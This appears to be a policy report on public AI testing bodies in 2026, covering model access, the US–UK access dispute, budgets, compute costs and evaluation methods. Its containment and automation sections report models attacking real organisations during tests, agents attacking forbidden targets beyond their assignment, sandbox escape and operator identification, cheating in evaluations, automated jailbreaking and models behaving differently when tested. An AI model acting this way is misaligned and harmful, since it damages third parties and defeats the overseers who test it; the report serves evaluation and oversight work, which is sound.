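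Access is harder to secure for models that a company uses only internally. In a letter published on 30 November, UK AISI's leaders warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models in their own laboratories for months before release, and that some of these models may never reach the market. According to Inc. Russia, they concluded that governments may learn of real capabilities only after a long delay. Any right of access that depends on release, whether in law or by agreement, is of little use while a model remains internal.

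The EU's legal powers also can't override those of the United States. If the United States banned a developer from sharing a model with foreigners while the Commission demanded to test it, the developer would have to break American or European rules, or keep the model out of the European market. The events of June 2026 show that this is a real risk.

### Downloading open-weight models

A tester with enough computing power can read an open-weight model's activations, fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards. This amounts to white-box access without a deadline or anyone's permission. It is especially valuable for Chinese models, because the Network has no Chinese member that could test them before release. The developer may still withhold its training data and internal test results, so the tester may not get the information part of AL3.

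The main limitation is that the strongest models are closed. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If time horizons double every four months, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks two to three times as long as open models can. A body that tests only open models is therefore several months behind the frontier, though the gap is narrowing.

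Testing by download also happens only after the developer has made the most important decision, which is whether to release the model. If a test goes badly, no one can recall the copies people have already made, whereas the developer of a closed model can still delay or restrict it.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it was too powerful for general release. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. UK AISI also received the model, and in May it reported on a newer version. In June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of very few organisations that had been able to use Mythos and Fable before release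 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A government outside that group could not buy or download the model. It knew about the model's ability to attack a simulated company network from start to finish only through Anthropic and what UK AISI chose to publish. It could not use the model to run its own tests on software such as that in its power stations or tax offices. Meanwhile, members of Project Glasswing had time to look for weaknesses in their systems before models of similar strength became common.

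Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, which suggests that a government that had to wait for a downloadable model comparable to Mythos Preview would have waited from April until some time between August and November 2026. The wait may well have been longer, because Mythos Preview was far above the earlier trend. However long it was, the government could start testing such a model only on the day attackers could also download it.

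### The interruption of British access in 2026

Britain was on the favoured side of that divide until September, though there had been warnings. Earlier in the year the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a second-hand summary in Russian of Financial Times reporting, dates the restrictions to June and says that US authorities had found a way around the safeguards on Fable and Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks, and the European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners. In August, by the same account, Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of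 what losing access would mean.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that UK AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. The company gave no reason, but said it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked for the exclusion, but they had no confirmation. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British worries that only Washington would review frontier models from then on.

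In a letter that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes his view that the institute's relationships let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps".

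That defence is fair if the institute's job is to track how capable AI has become, because one leading model can stand in for another. But it fails for questions about a specific model, since tests of Astra can't show whether Anthropic's safeguards hold or how Mythos 5.1 behaves when it runs unsupervised.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before Politico's report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met President Trump in New York, on a trip where he promoted UK AISI as a leader in AI safety.

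A senior US official explained to Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI's early access to Astra seems inconsistent with that policy, unless the US had already finished reviewing Astra by then.

It is also unclear how much the request changed. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but the launch came more than three weeks before the first report of the request. OpenAI and Anthropic both released further models on 22 September, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. A request is weaker than an order, but a company that had recently lost its foreign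 customers because of an American ban had good reason to treat one as binding.

The block ended on or shortly before 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The US government has given no public reason for the reversal.

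On 12 October Narayan said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though The Indian Express noted that he did not name them all. Asked how lasting the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access to Argon was weak evidence of the reversal, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. The institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, are better evidence that OpenAI, at least, was cooperating fully again. It is not publicly known whether the institute ever got access to Mythos 5.1.

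Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the report of the request to the report that it had ended. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by then. Even 17 days is more than twice as long as UK AISI had with Sonnet 4.5, so an interruption of that length can take up all the time available for a pre-release test.

At the end of November Burnham offered the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He also called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. Britain can lend its specialists and test software, but presumably not the models that it holds only with the consent of American companies and, as became clear in September, the American government.

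### Reasons for limiting access

Developers have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues describe how someone with token probabilities can work out a model's size and parts of its design. A tester who probes the classifiers learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for an attack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Outside tests also take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up and supervise access while a release date approaches.

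Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that existing precautions can deal with most of these risks. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers use it through a programming interface, without giving them the parameters. It can issue accounts that expire, log everything the testers do and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Other industries routinely take such precautions with auditors and inspectors. Agreed standards would reduce the time companies now spend negotiating each test, and a single contact person could handle the rest.

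This reply is convincing for AL2, mainly because developers have already granted most of what AL2 requires, at various times and to various outsiders. It is less convincing for AL3. Nobody has tried white-box testing by outsiders on a closed frontier model, and a tester with enough access to activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model. Secure enclaves, which let a tester analyse a model without seeing its parameters, still handle very large computations poorly and require all parties to be online at the same time. On-site testing avoids some of these problems, but the developer then controls the building, the equipment and the hours.

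The American government argues instead that if a new model can find weaknesses in important computer systems, every additional holder makes a leak or theft more likely, and that a government that repairs its own systems first reduces the damage. Wanting a short head start is reasonable. But Britain has the same interest in repairing its systems, and its government answered that "these risks do not stop at national borders". Delaying UK AISI's access also does little to keep a model out of dangerous hands if the developer is about to sell it to the public. A delay makes more sense for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations could use.

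The argument also supports a delay but not an open-ended exclusion, and outsiders can't tell which the United States intended. Semafor reports that the Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, although organisations on the left and the right have asked for it. An ally that knew how long the American review lasts could plan its own test for the day after. Without a published limit, the ally has to keep staff and computers ready for a model that may arrive next week or not at all.

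## Staff, money, computing power and secure test environments

A testing body must pay its staff and run its computers whether or not a developer sends it a model. UK AISI is the best-funded of these bodies, and its figures are the best guide to these costs.

### What the British and American bodies have

| Date | Body | Staff | Money | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | The British department that later housed UK AISI | 1 AI researcher | — | — |
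| May 2024 | UK AISI | More than 30 technical researchers | — | — |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | £66 million a year | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion |
| September 2026 | CAISI (now CAISSI) | — | $10 million a year | — |
| October 2026 | UK AISI | — | A further £120 million announced | — |

The British staff figures come from UK AISI itself. The first two are from a 2024 post by its chair about his first year, and the mid-2026 row is from the institute's description of its own resources. The American figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026. Comparable figures are not established for the EU AI Office or the institutes of Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and Kenya, so the table can't be used to rank the Network's members.

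British funding looks fairly secure. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists £240 million for the institute in a spending plan for 2026/27 to 2029/30, an average of £60 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the extra £120 million as a total, not an annual sum. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, almost half the current budget.

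The American centre's $10 million is roughly an eighth of what UK AISI gets, at recent exchange rates. The comparison is loose because the centre is part of NIST and can presumably draw on NIST's laboratories and staff.

The £1.5 billion is the value of public supercomputers on which the institute has priority, not money it can spend. Those machines can run open-weight models, but a closed model normally stays on its developer's servers, so a tester must either pay for usage or get it free from the developer. The Treasury also announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in model credits, about three times UK AISI's annual budget. Relying on such credits saves a public laboratory money, but it lets the suppliers decide how much work the laboratory can do.

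Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up UK AISI, told CEPA, a think tank, that the institute's success came from early political will, freedom to operate and top talent, as well as funding. He is not a neutral source, but the backgrounds of the institute's senior staff support his point about talent. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ. CEPA adds that hiring from the leading laboratories helped the institute to win the companies' trust.

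Hiring this way has a drawback, because a tester who used to work for a developer, or hopes to, may go easy on it. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cooling-off period before people move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The proposal concerns private auditors, but the reason for it applies equally to a public body. Yet a strict rule would have kept out some of the people who made UK AISI credible, and a new institute would have few other places to find such people.

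The worldwide supply of such people is small. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) claimed that the institute's testing team was the biggest of any government-backed AI body. If all ten Network members had 100 technical staff, the total would be 1,000, but as the British team is the largest, the real total is probably a few hundred. This is a rough inference and leaves out private evaluators. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of private auditors, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on governments for all the expertise, but warn against letting quality slip.

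### How a study graded 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers many more countries in much less depth. Published in November, it assesses 24 countries, including China, India and every country in the Network except Kenya. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and researchers at Chinese institutions wrote the report.

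The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public documents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on each indicator, from S at the top to D at the bottom. They did not add up points. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. For benchmarks and datasets that test AI safety, the conditions are:

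| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A public benchmark or testing tool and a public dataset, with records of maintenance and use by foreign institutions, plus either international joint testing or an official testing platform |
| A | A maintained benchmark or dataset, plus joint testing, an official platform or use abroad |
| B | A benchmark or dataset, plus at least one of maintenance, joint testing, an official platform or use abroad |
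| C | A benchmark, a dataset or an official platform |
| D | None of these |

The study treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". These tiers made up 51% of the grades for institutions and organisation, but only 34% of those for technical safety and evaluation. Eleven of the 24 countries received an S or A for safety research, and five did so for controls on deployment. The published totals imply that eight or nine did so for benchmarks and datasets, and eight or nine for adversarial testing. Only seven received an S or A on the indicator that covers government bodies, funding and the capacity to implement policy.

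High-income countries did better overall. As a group, the three poorest countries in the sample (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) were especially weak in technical testing.

These grades reward publication, so a university that posts a dataset online can raise its country's tier even if the government has no testers, while a government that tests models in secret gets no credit for it. The researchers acknowledge that finding no evidence of capacity does not prove there is none, and they reject any use of the results as a ranking.

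The choice of questions is a bigger problem for judging standing capacity. None of the 130 questions covers how many testers a country employs, how much computing power they have or which closed models they can access. Records of activity count if they date from January 2024 or later, so a body that has since stopped publishing, as the American centre has, still gets credit for its earlier work. Taking part in one joint exercise can also help a country on several indicators. A country in a high tier has published relevant work since 2024, but it may not be able to test a new model.

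### Why each round of testing costs more

The computing bill for a test is a simple product:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Evaluators need more attempts because the margin of error in a success rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts. If a model solves a task half the time, METR's six attempts leave a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Getting within 10 points of the true rate with 95% confidence takes about 96 attempts. Six attempts per task are enough for METR because it fits its curve to 228 tasks. A government that wants to know how reliably a model can carry out one particular attack can't pool results across tasks in this way.

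Testers can save some of this money. UK AISI has released a program called optstop, which repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. Tasks that a model almost always solves or almost always fails need fewer attempts than others for the same precision (only about 18 if the model solves the task 95% of the time), so giving every task the same number of attempts wastes a lot of computing power on them.

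The number of tokens per attempt is harder to cut. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with different token limits. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that higher limits raised success rates by up to 25%, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software development. Models also needed more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer, and newer models gained more from higher limits. A body that keeps an old limit to save money will therefore underestimate the newest models most and make progress look slower than it is.

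AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier project with the security company Irregular, found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. By July 2026 the institute was advising people to read any estimate of a model's cyber risk together with the budget used to produce it. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

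A hypothetical suite of 100 tasks, with six attempts at each, would use at most 1.5 billion tokens under UK AISI's limit of 2.5 million per attempt. It would use up to 60 billion under the limit of 100 million per attempt that the institute sets in its larger exercises. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, the maximum cost of testing one model rises from $3,000 to $120,000. At the higher limit, testing 20 models a year on this suite alone would cost up to $2.4 million, which is about 3% of the British budget but nearly a quarter of the American one.

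METR (2026) suggests a way to decide where the larger budget is worthwhile. If a model's score hardly changes with spending, testers can spend a reasonable amount and report the score alone. If the score keeps rising, they need a measure that accounts for spending. An evaluation body could first try a sample of tasks at several spending limits, then save the full budget for those where the score is still rising.

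Staff often cost more than computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000, at $168 for a typical run. Building the range took five months. One specialist on £60,000 a year would have cost £25,000 over those months, and a project of that size surely needed several. UK AISI said in 2024 that its first test suites had taken "thousands of hours" to build, and the tasks were much easier then than they are now.

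Specialists also can't easily do each other's work. A chemist can't judge whether a cyber range is realistic, and CEPA points out that private evaluators have specialised for this reason, such as METR in autonomous abilities and Apollo Research in deceptive behaviour. A government that wants to cover all the main risks has to employ several small expert teams or pay outsiders. UK AISI does both, with more than £15 million for grants.

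Human baselines add to the cost of testing, and the next suite could need about four person-years of timed work. METR notes that human results help testers generalise to new tasks, but that many of these comparisons stop being useful as models become very good. Governments may end up spending the most on human baselines just as they become less informative.

### How far AI can take over the testing

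If AI could build, run and check the tests, testing capacity would grow as the models improved. Some of this is already possible. UK AISI has an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that finds ways around the strongest safeguards. Its engineers have also used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform. Both jobs suit a machine because people can easily check whether an attack got past a safeguard and whether a setting is wrong.

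The choice of what to test is much harder to check in this way. The evaluations that METR asked models to design may have run well, but its staff judged none of them useful. Unless that changes, AI can make each test cheaper but can't design useful new ones.

For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI staff analysed 6,390 test records, many of them dozens of pages long. They found refusals, faulty use of tools and typical ways in which the models failed. The institute warns that a bug may stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise do. Cheating can make an agent seem more capable than it is, and in July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

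Reading all 6,390 records at an hour each would take one person more than three years. UK AISI has therefore released Transect, a program that helps testers follow an agent's work, pick out what needs a closer look and check their interpretation against the record. A tester could go further and let an AI model clear most of the records, then read a random sample of those it cleared. If the model had missed a serious problem in 1% of them, a sample of 300, which would take about two months to read, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those records. The tester would still have to recognise the problem, and the sample would probably miss much rarer problems.

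How much time AI saves on an evaluation depends on which part it takes over. Suppose an evaluation takes three working days of automated tests and ten of manual work, which is close to UK AISI's pilot schedule. Making the automated tests instant would shorten the evaluation only from 13 days to ten. If AI also did four-fifths of the manual work, two days would remain, and the same staff could test about six times as many models. That gain would happen only once, while tasks that double in length every four months become eight times longer each year.

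A public testing body is also meant to check developers independently, and it loses some of that independence if it uses the developer's own models to do the checking. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them may overlook the same behaviour in its successor. UK AISI already tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Staff at a testing body need to establish this about a model before they let it review evaluations. Using a competing company's model, or an open-weight model on the testing body's own computers, would reduce the dependence on any one developer, though different models may still make similar mistakes.

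Brundage and colleagues would automate audit procedures wherever feasible and continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour through its programming interface. Things that change more slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, would get periodic deep assessments, with a further review after each major release or serious incident. They also argue that much of the confidential evidence requires expert interpretation. Even with most of the repetitive checking automated, an evaluation body would therefore still need staff who understand the evidence well enough to disagree with a developer.

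### Keeping a tested agent away from real systems

Containment is the set of barriers that keep a model in a cyber test from breaking into anything except its target. The model works as an agent in a "sandbox", an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. The sandbox connects only to simulated services, any passwords the agent can find there don't work elsewhere, and testers can stop the run at any time. These barriers depend on correct settings. If one mistake leaves a route to the internet open, an agent told to attack a practice company may attack a real one.

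AI models attacked real organisations during evaluations more than once in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that another incident happened during training rather than a test, when an OpenAI model got past its safeguards and hacked an Australian government health statistics website.

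UK AISI also had an incident, in which AI agents took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Smaller bodies shouldn't assume that their own barriers will hold, since even the best-funded public tester can lose control of a routine test.

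Testers can't rely on telling a model which targets are off limits. In September the institute ran tests in full simulation, so that nothing real could be harmed, to see whether models would go beyond their assignment. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on forbidden targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Access with the safeguards off is therefore the most dangerous to handle, though testers also learn the most from it.

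UK AISI published SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to test whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In another experiment, it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research, all without needing to escape. Leaks of this kind could expose staff and also distort results, because an agent that has identified its operator as a government tester has good reason to infer that it is being tested.

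Stronger containment can make a test less realistic. Real attackers can use the internet, with its software libraries and millions of ordinary machines, while a sealed network has only what the testers put there. Some models may do worse without those resources, and others may notice they are missing. Testers can simulate more of the outside world, but this takes more specialist work. Larger token budgets make containment harder, because an agent with more attempts at its task also has more chances to find a way out of the sandbox.

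On 1 October UK AISI described recent changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. The British government has since set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That sum is equivalent to more than half of UK AISI's annual budget. A government that wants to start testing dangerous models should plan from the beginning for security engineers and incident response as well as testers.

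Testing bodies could avoid some of these mistakes if they learned about one another's. The World Internet Conference study found that only six of its 24 countries had all three of an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and a public record of handling one. Seven had stable arrangements for sharing such information across borders or holding joint exercises. The study recommends connecting incident reporting with emergency response, and its indicators give credit for reporting near misses, such as a sandbox failure caught in time. A tester may hesitate to report a near miss because it relies on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model. A legal duty would help, because the developer could no longer blame the tester for reporting.

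## Agreeing on common test methods

Two institutes with good staff, enough computing power and access to the same model can still report different results for it. Part of the difference is due to chance, and the rest comes from each institute's choices about prompts, scoring and how many attempts the model gets. An official who sees only the two scores can't tell these causes apart.

### How much of the difference is luck

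Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 30% of independent attempts. An institute that runs the test once has a 70% chance of seeing the model fail, and may then report that it lacks the ability. An institute that runs the test ten times has only about a 3% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.7^10).

Ten attempts are usually enough to show that a model has such an ability, but too few to measure its success rate precisely. On "The Last Ones", the older version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10, which gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 11–60% and 31–83%. The intervals overlap, so these runs alone don't establish that the newer version is better. If two institutes each gave ten runs to a single model with a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. A tester who wants an 80% chance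 of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60% needs about 42 runs of each version.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's AI Safety Institute, gives an example with more data. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74–89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The paper proposes reporting such intervals for almost all evaluations. Checking whether intervals overlap is only a rough way to compare models, though. The intervals for scores of 75 and 87 out of 100 also overlap, but two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time.

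In AI 800-3, NIST published a more refined method that uses statistical models to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores. NIST demonstrated it on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks, and in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

### How scoring and set-up change a result

More attempts don't help if two institutes turn the attempts into a score differently. The table shows what each method would give, on average, for the model that succeeds 30% of the time. (These are calculations, not published results.)

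| How the institute scores the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 30% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 97% |
| Success in most of five attempts | 16% |
| Average over all attempts, with an AI grader that wrongly passes one failure in ten | 37% |

Only the last row contains a mistake. The second row uses pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a success rate of p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k suits questions about attackers, while the third row is closer to what an employer wants to know.

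Cheating can make a much bigger difference. In June 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting such a run as a failure lowers the horizon, and counting it as a success raises it. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which at a four-month doubling time equals a year and a half of progress. (The two higher figures also lie far beyond the 16 hours up to which METR considered its tasks reliable.)

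Two institutes evaluating the same model may not be testing quite the same thing, as the Network (NAAIMES) explains in its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Companies that host the same model can serve it with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the parameters at lower precision or lets the model read less text at a time. Testers also choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and more reasoning generally raises both the score and the cost. Answers vary from run to run even when the tester sets "temperature", the usual control for randomness, to zero.

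### The principles of February 2026

In San Diego in December 2025, network members discussed what makes a good evaluation. Two months later, they published eight points of agreement in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should set their objectives before designing a test, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and decide whether they want a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. Evaluators should check the quality of their results even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and state the main findings in words non-specialists understand. Results should include uncertainty estimates and reflect realistic conditions. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently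 across them.

Few evaluators would object to these principles, partly because they contain no numbers. The point about repeatable methods is the most demanding, because an institute can repeat another member's test only if that member describes it.

Members left five questions open:

- Should every evaluation start from a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
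- What should evaluators test first when resources are limited?
- Which information should they share, and which should they keep back?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test AI systems, meaning whole products, and not just the models inside them?

On the first question, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had already argued in *Declare and Justify* for a stricter approach, in which developers who rely on evaluations state and justify the assumptions behind them, and outside experts review the justifications. Two such assumptions are that the testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm and that they have drawn out its full ability.

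A third concerns the tasks themselves. Testers rarely ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they use a substitute task. Failure on the substitute is reassuring only if any model capable of the real attack could also do the substitute. For example, a model that fails a test of writing malicious code might still find the code online. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for a model that acts on its own.

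### What the July 2026 guidance tells evaluators to do

The Network wrote this voluntary guidance for third-party evaluators who use existing tests graded by a program or an AI model. It covers the work from choosing an objective to finding bugs in the finished test.

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing, define the ability they want to measure and list what the test leaves out. If the ability has several parts, they should measure each part separately. They should then survey the available benchmarks and read some of the questions where possible. A benchmark is a poor choice if it is saturated or if the models may have seen its questions in training. Human baselines make a benchmark more useful.

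To make results comparable, NAAIMES advises always scoring every model with the same criteria and the same graders. Prompts and settings can differ if the goal is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Two institutes that follow this advice can therefore use different prompts and get different scores, but their records should show why.

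For elicitation, the guidance divides the test questions into three sets that share no items. Testers use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves. They use another 70–80% to improve prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a tester with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

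A tester might try 20 equally good prompts on the same 25 questions and report only the best result. If the prompts' results vary independently, a model with a true success rate of 50% will then appear to score nearly 70%. Scoring the chosen prompt on new questions removes this error.

The split also roughly doubles the margin of error, because only about 25 of 100 questions remain for the final score. It is hardest to apply to long tasks. A suite such as UK AISI's, with six tasks of eight hours or more, would have only one or two of them left for the final result.

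When an AI model does the grading, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements. They should run each question several times and choose the number of questions based on the precision they need. Before the full run, they should do small trial runs to check that everything works. They can also compare the trial scores with the developer's published ones, since a large discrepancy may mean that the model is running in a degraded form. However, if an institute keeps adjusting its test until the scores match, its evaluation is no longer independent.

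The rules on records are the most concrete. Evaluators should keep:

- the full inputs and outputs of the tested model and of any AI grader
- the model's version and the company that served it
- the exact version of the test code
- the prompts, settings and scoring rules, including those tried and dropped
- a label on each run that says whether it was for debugging, development or the final result

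A second institute can use these records to find out whether a disagreement came from the prompt, the grader or chance. If it had only the two percentages, it would have to repeat both tests.

The guidance is weaker on cheating. It recommends turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment, and scanning transcripts with an AI model whose findings humans have checked on a sample. But it has no rule for scoring a run in which testers find cheating, so two institutes could follow every recommendation and one could still arrive at 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and the other at 270.

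The document's glossary describes a possible remedy, preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they receive the model. The glossary calls this best practice, but the main text never recommends it. An institute that had preregistered its treatment of cheating could not choose among the three figures afterwards.

The guidance's biggest limitation is its scope, which excludes tests of AI agents, safeguards and unprompted behaviour, expert assessments, and studies of how much AI helps people. It also doesn't cover how to design new tests or interpret results. It therefore applies to an exam like DualChem but not to Zero Energy, and most of the tests that have worried governments in 2026 are more like Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute says members will next work on further practices, particularly for agents.

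### Three members' answers to the open questions

Several members published papers alongside the July guidance. One of them, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), starts from the fact that people use products, which add documents, filters, memory and tools to a model. The same weakness has different effects depending on what has been added. A model on its own may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy and an agent may pay out the wrong refund.

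Testers should use an AI agent as its customers do, with the same tools and filters, but keep it away from live services. They should assess how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself. If an agent must follow a fixed procedure, it makes sense to check that it took every step in order. If it can choose its own approach, that check could wrongly fail a good solution that nobody expected, so testers should look for milestones, such as updating the right file. They should also compare what the agent did with what it claims to have done.

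The paper suggests two ways to set a pass mark when no general standard exists. Evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, or compare the system with its previous version, with people or with similar products. Both are practical for a hospital or a bank, but they make international comparison harder because a result for one hospital's system may not apply to another's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists comparability as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards.

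Canada's paper argues for as much transparency as possible, except for material that could help attackers or spoil the test. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and Network members, can receive more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need full details of the weaknesses to fix them. If a set of questions is too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can describe how it was made and checked, and perhaps add harmless artificial examples. Evaluators should also disclose any relationship with the developer.

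Secrecy keeps a test out of training data, but it also prevents others from checking the test. Canada suggests that impartial bodies, including Network members, keep part of each benchmark private as a control. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the published ones. Evaluators disagree about how much to keep private. According to the paper, it must be a large proportion, since developers can use published questions to generate similar training material.

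The French paper, by the national evaluation institute INESIA, is about scarce resources. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the paper recommends that evaluators first ask which decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with light testing and go deeper only where it finds something.

Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a report for the European Union, recommend a similar tiered approach, in which costly safety tests would apply only to models that reach a predefined capability threshold or will operate in high-risk areas. The EU AI Office has also helped write a paper on how to get useful information about risks without imposing too heavy a burden. The European Commission, announcing the paper in *New paper in Science* (2026), acknowledges that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward".

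Tiered testing saves money only if the first test rarely misses a dangerous model. Low token limits hold back the newest models more than older ones, so a cheap first test is most likely to wrongly clear the models that most need a closer look. An institute that uses tiers should keep the threshold for deeper testing low and occasionally run the full tests on a model that passed the first one.

### Other documents and shared software

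The Network's guidance builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft for comment from 30 January to 31 March 2026. The draft is voluntary, like the Network's guidance, and covers the same kind of automated test in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network mostly left out what the third part covers. In July the Network was still citing the January draft, which NIST may yet change.

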